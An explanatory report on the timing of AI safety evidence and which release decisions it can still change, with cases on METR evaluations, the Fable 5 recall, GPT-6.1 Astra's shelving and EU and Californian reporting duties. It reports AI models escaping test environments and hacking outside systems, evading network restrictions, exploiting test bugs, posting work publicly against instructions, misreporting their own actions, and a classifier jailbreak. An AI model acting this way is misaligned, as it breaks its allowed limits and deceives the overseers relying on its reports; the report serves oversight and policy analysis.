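# Safety evidence before and after release: when it reaches overseers and what it can still change

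## What is safety evidence, and who receives it when?

Safety evidence consists of the test results, incident reports and arguments that bear on whether a product is safe enough to use. For a new medicine, it includes clinical trials and doctors' reports of side effects. For a general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, it includes measurements of what the model can do, attempts to break through its protections, and accounts of what went wrong when people used it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that such models learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions. Their developers therefore depend on testing to find out what they have built.

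An overseer is anyone outside the product team who can act on this evidence: a board, an outside evaluator, a government body or the public. Some overseers see a result weeks before a model goes on sale, and others see it months afterwards. How much the delay matters depends on what they could have done with the result in the meantime.

### What the tests and reports measure

A capability test measures what a model can do when the testers try to get the best out of it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran one in November 2025 on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model attempted 170 tasks, nearly all in software, and METR already had estimates of how long each would take a skilled person. METR then fitted a curve of the model's success rate against those times and estimated that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 40 minutes (95% confidence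 interval 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes).

METR needed an argument to get from that number to a conclusion about whether the model was dangerous. It projected the trend six months ahead, compared the result with the skill a model would need to automate AI research or to survive outside human control, and concluded that the risk was low. The argument also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not independently verify, for example that training had not pushed the model to hide its reasoning. The measurement itself can also be in doubt. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol the following June, the model often exploited bugs in the test. The result was about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and METR treated neither figure as a robust measurement.

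A safeguard test checks whether the protections around a model hold when somebody tries to get past them. Testers often call this red-teaming, although some also use that term for experts probing a model's capabilities. In one common version, the tester hides an instruction in a web page or e-mail that the model will read, then sees whether the model follows it. The result is the attacker's success rate. A 2025 update in the *International AI Safety Report* series, which Bengio chairs, put that rate at around half for sophisticated attackers with ten attempts.

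An incident report describes a failure that happened in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited number of its staff a model built for long-running tasks, and they ran into new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. A report like this proves that a failure can happen, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it happens, since nobody chose the cases to be representative.

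### Who the overseers are and what they can do

The people with the most direct power over a release are inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Leadership can hold a model back because of a single result, but it also bears the commercial cost of doing so, which is one reason to have people outside the company review the evidence.

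Outside evaluators such as METR have expertise and some access, but almost no formal power. Developers decide whether to give them early access to a model, and evaluators rarely get it more than a few weeks before launch, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements and submit their publications for the company's approval. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work. METR reports that OpenAI's reviews have not changed its conclusions, but it also warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not mistake the arrangement for formal oversight. Evaluators can tell the developer about something it missed and publish what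 their contracts allow.

A newer arrangement gives evaluators access to a developer's live internal systems. METR piloted the first such arrangement in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

Government institutes also run tests, and can add national-security expertise that private testers lack. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models both before and after release. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that the science is too young for such tests to certify a model as safe. The institute's staff saw the results as a way to check companies' claims and keep government informed.

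The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. By November 2026 the Associated Press was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in a story PBS News carried as *AP sources* (2026). The story reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A presidential order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The accompanying testing framework is voluntary, and the White House had still not published it on September 10, 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

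Unlike these institutes, regulators can compel companies to act. The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think-tank briefing. California has a transparency law for the most advanced models, and OpenAI (2026) has published a governance framework explaining how its practices align with that law and with the EU's code of practice. Reporting duties differ between laws.

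The public usually receives safety evidence last. Its main source is the system card (some companies say model card), in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. Developers sometimes publish it late. A system card gives its readers no power to stop a launch, but a hospital can decide not to buy the model, and a researcher can try to reproduce the results and object publicly if that fails.

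### Produced, received, published

Safety evidence is produced when somebody runs a test or records an incident, received when it later reaches an overseer, and published when anyone can read it. Each overseer has its own date of receipt. A developer's statement that outside experts tested a model "before release" covers only when the test was run. It could be true even if the company's board saw the findings on the morning of the launch and its customers saw them a month later.

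GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a good case for pulling the dates apart.

| Date (2025) | What happened | Who then had METR's findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 10 | METR received its first version of GPT-5 | Nobody; testing was about to start |
| August 1 | METR shared preliminary results with OpenAI | METR and OpenAI |
| August 7 | OpenAI released GPT-5 and METR published its report | Anyone |

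The August dates have support from METR. Sato, a METR employee, wrote on the forum LessWrong that METR had shared an interim report with OpenAI on August 1, and METR lists its GPT-5 report under August 7. The July 10 date is a little less certain. It comes from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model, spot-checked, and advises readers to verify. But the date fits METR's statement, quoted in the list, that the evaluation took three weeks.

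METR had about three weeks to produce its evidence, and OpenAI then had the preliminary results for six days while the public did not. METR's published conclusion was that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to bring the dangers it was looking for. If the results had been alarming, OpenAI could have used those six days to postpone the launch, but its customers would have found out only after they had the model, if at all.

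The published report also left out a little material from the full one. According to Sato, METR had redacted details of the questions it had asked OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the August 1 interim report. Sato said none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that for GPT-5, OpenAI had given evaluators a lot more access than usual. A year earlier, according to miclchen's list, METR received OpenAI's o1-preview on September 3, 2024 and finished testing on September 9, three days before the launch. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, but the public waited twelve weeks for METR's report, which METR dates August 7.

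Even the date when evidence was produced can be unclear, because the model keeps changing while evaluators test it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR received an early checkpoint (a saved version of a model still in development) on November 4, 2025 and another on November 7. It learned on November 11 that the second checkpoint was final. On November 12 it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. Most of the results in the published report therefore date from after November 12, although the evaluation officially took two weeks.

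Contracts help explain why findings are so often published on launch day. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI has made public, findings from a model are confidential until the public can use that model. OpenAI also reserves the right to approve the text that is published, and one of the excerpts keeps results from versions that are never released confidential even after the launch.

### From training to later updates

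Developers train a model by first exposing it to enormous amounts of data over weeks or months, then alternately adjusting and testing it until it meets their specifications. Nearly all the evidence from this first stage stays inside the company.

Deployment means putting a model to use, inside the company or outside it. It often begins with internal use, when staff work with a model that nobody else can access. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know especially little about this stage. It can last a while. In its projections for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similarly capable models for 60 days before the release. METR chose that number before OpenAI had told it anything about such use.

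Release makes the model available to people outside the company. In a staged release, the developer first offers the model to a small group or in a limited form, then widens access. In a general release, any customer can use the model. Some models never reach general release. In spring 2026, Anthropic published a 245-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided against general release, as R&D World reported. The public usually gets a model before the evidence about it, but in this case it got the evidence without access to the model.

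After release, developers retrain models, attach new tools and change the filters around them, so evidence from launch day may describe a system that is no longer in use. It can be hard to tell whether it does. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results under family names such as gpt-5-thinking, while the company offers programmers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that an auditor cannot work out from the card which dated version produced the published safety scores. The AI Security Institute would like systems to be tested again whenever they change significantly or outsiders discover a new way of getting more capability out of them. In medicine, collecting safety evidence after a product is on sale is called post-market surveillance.

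The effect that late safety evidence can have depends heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers its provider controls, so if a serious problem turns up, the provider can withdraw access for everyone at once. This stops further harm but does not undo harm already done. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer cannot recall those copies, and CFG's *Beyond the binary* notes that others can retrain the model to get around its safeguards. Developers also have trouble tracking the copies, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that after release they cannot revise the choices they made in training.

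For an open-weight model, the most important safety evidence has to exist before launch. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Outside assessors reviewed the method, and OpenAI changed parts of it in response. Evaluators often don't get the chance to give input before release. METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. One of those models, DeepSeek-R1, was already free to download when METR published its report, so no finding could have led to the recall of existing copies.

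A test result that arrives too late for one decision can still change another, such as whether a business installs the model. In decision theory, the value of information is how much better the expected outcome is when a decision can depend on a result, so a late result may have no value for one decision and a lot for the next. Earlier evidence isn't always better, though. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments: those that act too early can entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. An early result may be wrong or incomplete, and sharing it has its own risks. These drawbacks have to be weighed against what an overseer loses if the result comes later.

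## Which decisions can evidence still change at each stage?

Safety evidence that arrives during training can lead the developer to stop the training. If it arrives a month after launch, the developer may still be able to restrict or withdraw the model, but can't undo what people have already done with it. The table lists the decisions that remain at each stage.

| Stage | Decisions still open | What nobody can undo any more |
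| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Whether to go on training, whether to change the method, how well to guard the weights (the model's parameters) | Theft of the weights; anything the model has done outside its test environment |
| Internal use | Whether staff may use the model, which company systems it may reach, whether to pause access | Anything the model has published, deleted or sent to outsiders |
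| Finished model, before release | Whether to release it at all, to whom, with which safeguards, and whether to publish the weights | The time and money spent on training; the effects of internal use |
| After release, hosted model | Whether to patch it, restrict it, recall it, warn the public or change the next model | Harm already done; answers that users have already saved |
| After release, open-weight model | Whether to warn the public, strengthen defences or change the next model | Harm already done; every copy that people have downloaded |

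OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, uses a similar division into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). In practice the stages overlap. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI was preparing GPT-6 Astra for release while it held back larger training runs for later versions.

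### From training to the release decision

That July, some of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Early tests also suggested that Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls Critical. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

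Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the higher level, Critical, also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to deploy it. If OpenAI had tested only the finished model, it could have found that it had trained a Critical model without the safeguards its own rules require.

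Some evidence is useful only if somebody acts on it within hours. On September 20, an AI agent in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause and added barriers. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring this closely added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

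Company policies give more detail on when to stop development than on when to resume it. One element listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the right protections are in place. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a search for conditions for resuming that found no numbers and no solid framework, except for standards on protecting weights. The company must therefore judge for itself when the evidence is sufficient, and each week of delay costs it money. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Overseers could check that documentation if the company showed it to them.

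Developers can also use an early result to decide how carefully to guard the weights. A thief who copies the weights gets a working model that the developer can't switch off, and better security after the theft protects only the next model. OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of Astra and similar models. It also didn't let staff use the model until it had passed an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as people intend.

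Internal use gives a model many more ways to cause trouble. At this stage OpenAI's models can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI can pause access, as it did with the long-running model it gave to some of its staff in 2026, but a pause doesn't always reverse the effects. In one internal test, that model posted its work on a public website although OpenAI had told it to share the results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but participants in a public programming contest had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The work was a harmless way to train a small model faster, but OpenAI would have closed the entry just as late if it had contained a trade secret or instructions for an attack.

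Once a model is finished, the developer can still delay its release, strengthen its safeguards or limit who can use certain functions. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, so it delayed parts of the release and strengthened the model's safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, the company planned to offer the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first, and it warned everyone else that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. These choices were easier to make before anyone outside the company relied on the model.

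### Claude Fable 5: withdrawn three days after launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work, much as Mythos Preview had earlier that year. Fable 5 was released for general use with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for dangerous content. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

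Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that somebody who got slightly past the classifiers would still reach only material that posed little danger.

In the weeks before launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's teams spent thousands of hours trying to break these protections, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic said at launch that it did not think any developer could prevent every narrower jailbreak.

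Researchers at Amazon found a way past one of the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

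The government cited national security, fearing that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards and misuse the models, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible fear that a China-linked group would gain access, based on anonymous sources. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details.

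Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that a narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted it to use that power through a transparent process set out in law and to base its decisions on technical facts.

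The company's best evidence came from tests on other models. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the tests described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If that is right, shutting off Fable 5 did very little to keep attackers from getting this particular help.

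These tests don't show how far someone might have taken the technique with more time, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer. The Next Web describes the bypass as a route to Mythos's abilities, while Anthropic says it exposed nothing unique to Mythos. By the day of the directive, the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, which made it hard for the two sides to argue about the same facts.

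Over the following two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but more often flags harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations (more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the directive. The Next Web reports that, in exchange, Anthropic had agreed to watch for and address security problems, contribute to standards for later models and report malicious activity to the government.

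It is worth asking why a complaint about one technique led to a complete shutdown. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, describe five kinds of response to a problem with a released model:

- restricting particular users
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing or filtering some of its abilities
- forbidding certain uses
- shutting it down

The directive restricted only particular users, but Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from the rest, so it shut off access for everyone. A better filter, a much milder measure, ended the episode. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to prepare their tools and procedures before an incident, and to plan fallbacks for customers who depend on the model. After the directive, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos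 5*, to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality.

If Amazon's report had arrived a week before launch, Anthropic could have postponed the release and trained the same classifier first. Users would still have had the extra false alarms, but nobody would have lost a model they were already working with. People would still have disagreed over how serious the finding was. Developers had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, and governments had no agreed standard for when to act on one.

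Anthropic has since begun drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, which a June 2 presidential order had asked companies to provide. So a finding that came too late to affect the launch of Fable 5 may still affect the launch of its successors.

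### GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved before launch

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing, Zeff reported in the Wall Street Journal (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

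Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls the decision a delay. It says the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. That suggests why the company didn't simply add a filter and launch a few weeks late. Anthropic had to block one known technique, whereas OpenAI's problem was how the model behaved when honest people gave it ordinary work, and the persistence that made it useful may have been part of the cause. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model, so it could keep at least some of the benefit of the training it had paid for.

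Jackson notes that on the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute reported problems with the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It often appeared aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

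OpenAI's own tests before the release had suggested the opposite, and OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. By the time the institute published its findings, withdrawing the model would have taken it away from its users, whereas keeping GPT-6.1 Astra off the market took no model away from existing users.

### Who bore the cost

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its customers lost a tool they were paying for and had perhaps built into their work. The organisations using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems lost it for two weeks. Anthropic had to send paying customers elsewhere while preparing for its initial public offering. Bove points out that the possibility of the government switching off its models could complicate the offering. Programmers who had done nothing wrong then faced the extra false alarms. For three days, the public had also been exposed to whatever risk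 the bypass created, although Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result.

OpenAI suffered most of the visible harm from shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. It lost its October launch and had to announce this the day before its annual developer conference. Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. People who would have benefited from a more capable model also lost out, but they had not reorganised their work around it.

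The two cases differ in more than timing. OpenAI made its own decision about its model's behavior, while the government forced Anthropic to act over a safeguard against misuse. So the cases can't prove that earlier evidence always makes a problem easier to deal with. Still, there is a clear reason to expect that dealing with a problem after release will disrupt more people, because customers and other businesses start to depend on the model.

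Acting early mainly hurts the company that has to decide, which is a reason to worry about leaving the decision to that company. Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to shelve the model but argues that no private company should make that choice alone, because competitors can profit from its caution. O'Brien and colleagues list damage to reputation, lost money and legal risk as reasons developers may hesitate to act after release, and warn that a company that withdraws a model may fall behind rivals that care less about safety. An outside overseer with early access to the evidence would be under less of this pressure, but it would also need the power to act.

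### Why nobody can recall published weights

Fable 5 was a hosted model, so customers never had the weights. Each request went to computers run by Anthropic or one of its cloud partners, and once those computers stopped accepting requests, nobody could use the model.

A downloaded open-weight model runs without an account or any further contact with the developer. If the US government had sent its June directive to the developer of an open-weight model, the developer could have removed the files from its download page. That would have made the model harder for new users to get, but anyone with a copy could have kept using it or shared it.

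The milder responses have the same problem. A developer can't block a user who has no account with it, and can't limit the number of requests to a machine it doesn't control. Anyone who runs their own copy of a model can leave out a separate classifier like the one Anthropic added in June. Licence terms can forbid certain uses, but the developer has to find out who is breaking them. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their proposals because they consider the restrictions largely unenforceable for such models.

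If an open-weight model makes dangerous mistakes in ordinary work, the developer can still publish a corrected version, and careful users will want to install it. A patch does little against misuse, since an attacker has good reason to keep the old version. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies instead of running them themselves. Those companies can withdraw their copies, which would cut off casual users but not determined ones who have downloaded the model.

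Warnings remain possible at any time. A company that learns of a flaw can stop using the model, and potential targets can take precautions. A warning may also tell attackers what to look for, so its wording and timing matter.

Another response is to strengthen whatever people might use the model to attack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes giving defenders powerful AI so that they can find and fix software weaknesses before the ability to exploit them becomes widespread. Once a flaw is repaired, no model can exploit it, including copies that nobody can trace. But the owners of vulnerable systems have to install the repairs, and according to the same document, maintenance has been underfunded for decades.

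Developers and governments can also change the rules for later models. After a bad result on one open-weight model, its developer can decide to offer the next one only as a hosted service, or a regulator can require more testing before anyone publishes the weights of a similarly capable model. Neither measure affects the copies already in circulation. A developer that is unsure about a new model can host it first and decide whether to release the weights once it knows more.

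## When must AI developers report their results?

In December 2026, the main reporting rules for the leading American AI developers came from the European Union, California and a US presidential order. The rules call for evidence at different points in a model's life. None makes a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model, although the EU can have it taken off the market afterwards.

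| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Power to block a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act: notification | A model meets the Act's threshold, or the developer learns that it will | Two weeks | European Commission | No approval needed |
| EU Code of Practice: Model Report | The developer places a model on the EU market | By launch; the full report can follow up to 15 business days later | The Commission's AI Office | No approval needed; the Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
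| EU Code: updated report | The developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the earlier risk assessment | Update finished before the change goes live; AI Office access within five business days | AI Office | As above |
| EU Code: serious incident | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | As above |
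| California SB 53: public report | The developer makes a new frontier model available to others | By that time | The public | None |
| California SB 53: internal use | The developer assesses catastrophic risk from its own use of a model | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | None |
| California SB 53: critical safety incident | The developer discovers an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if harm is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | None |
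| Executive Order 14409 | The developer plans to give a covered model to trusted partners | Up to 30 days beforehand, voluntary | US government | None under the order |

New York also has a law for frontier developers, the RAISE Act, but it was not due to take effect until 2027.

### What the EU receives by launch day

The AI Act has extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause large-scale harm across the Union. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's threshold, which depends mainly on the computing power used in training, or of learning that it will. This duty can arise during training, so the Commission can learn that a powerful model is coming well before anyone has tested the finished version. But the notification only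 has to show that the model meets the threshold, so it may contain no safety results.

Developers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The exact deadlines are in the safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the Code is voluntary, but most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties and arguing that the Code goes far beyond the Act, as ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, and the Act doesn't set a number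 of days for that developer to report an incident.

Signatories first write a framework that describes how they test models and when they would consider a risk unacceptable. They must finalise it at least two weeks before placing the model on the market and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, within five business days of finalising it. The AI Office should therefore have it about a week before launch at the latest. The framework doesn't contain the new model's results.

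Those results go into the Model Report. It must include every evaluation result that matters for understanding the systemic risks, a description of how the testers got the model to perform at its best, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also include any available reports from the outside evaluators. An official who doubts the company's summary can look at the samples and ask for more.

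The company must write the Model Report before it places the model on the market. However, Measure 7.7 of the Code only requires the company to give the AI Office access by the time of the launch, so a link that starts working that morning would meet the deadline.

The company can also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the company thinks the risks are acceptable, what would undermine that conclusion and how it decided to go ahead, and describe any important changes the model brings to the wider risk landscape. The company can leave the detailed test results, the samples and the outside evaluators' reports for the full report. Until then, the AI Office may have the company's argument for releasing the model without most of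 the evidence needed to check it.

All of these launch deadlines depend on when the model first becomes available in the EU. A developer that launches first in the United States can wait to submit the report until it offers the model in the EU.

### What developers owe the EU after launch

After release, signatories must keep collecting evidence on whether the risks are still acceptable. Samwald and colleagues list eleven example methods, including user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released versions, and to the matching versions with the fewest safeguards. They don't have to give this access if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

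These evaluators have more freedom to publish than those whose contracts with OpenAI appeared earlier. If they follow the company's disclosure procedure, the company normally can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of their findings, unless publishing would materially increase the risk. The public could therefore wait about six weeks for an outside finding even when everyone follows the rules.

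Signatories must update the Model Report when they have good reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The timing depends on what changed. If a company deliberately gives a model new tools that materially change its abilities, it must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before customers get the change. If an outsider discovers a new way to get dangerous help from an unchanged model, the company only has to update the report within a "reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, the company must normally give the AI Office an update at least every six months. It can skip this if, for example, nothing about the model has changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

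Incident reports have much tighter deadlines:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to somewhere it shouldn't
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights

The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, or was reasonably likely to have been. The initial report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. The full analysis of the causes can come later, but the company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident being resolved.

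A weakness of this arrangement is that a company that doesn't look for incidents will become aware of fewer of them, and later. The monitoring duties are supposed to prevent this, but the Code leaves companies a lot of choice over how to monitor.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of whether the EU would hear about a serious incident promptly. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. His complaint is weak evidence that OpenAI missed a deadline, since a confidential report to the AI Office might not have reached him. But it suggests that confidential reporting leaves other overseers with little information.

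The public gets less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. The Code sets no date for publishing the summaries.

### What the AI Office can do with the evidence

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, seek access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

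The EU amended the AI Act a week before enforcement began, mainly to give companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems. The changes did not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

The European Commission calls the AI Office's technical dialogues with developers a "first tool of choice" and says it will use its formal powers where these are not enough. *Article 92*, in the Commission's text, allows officials to evaluate a model when the information they have gathered is insufficient, or when they want to investigate a systemic risk. They must first consult a board of national representatives. A request for access to the model, which can include its source code, must state the legal basis and reasons and set a deadline for the company.

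If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can request measures to reduce the risk. *Article 93* also allows it to request a restriction, withdrawal or recall where "necessary and appropriate". If the company offers commitments that would address the risk, the Commission can make them binding instead.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, says they went out on September 1, to more than 30 companies. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman, asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, told reporters on September 11 that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

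By October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) cites in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Lawyers disagreed over how far the AI Act reaches in such cases. A regulator that receives hundreds of pages on launch day also needs enough staff to read them quickly, and the AI Office may have too few. The think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

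### California: disclosure without a veto

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies much more on public disclosure. Developers must publish a framework for managing risks and post a report on their website before they make a new frontier model available to others, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Customers can therefore read the report at the same time as state officials.

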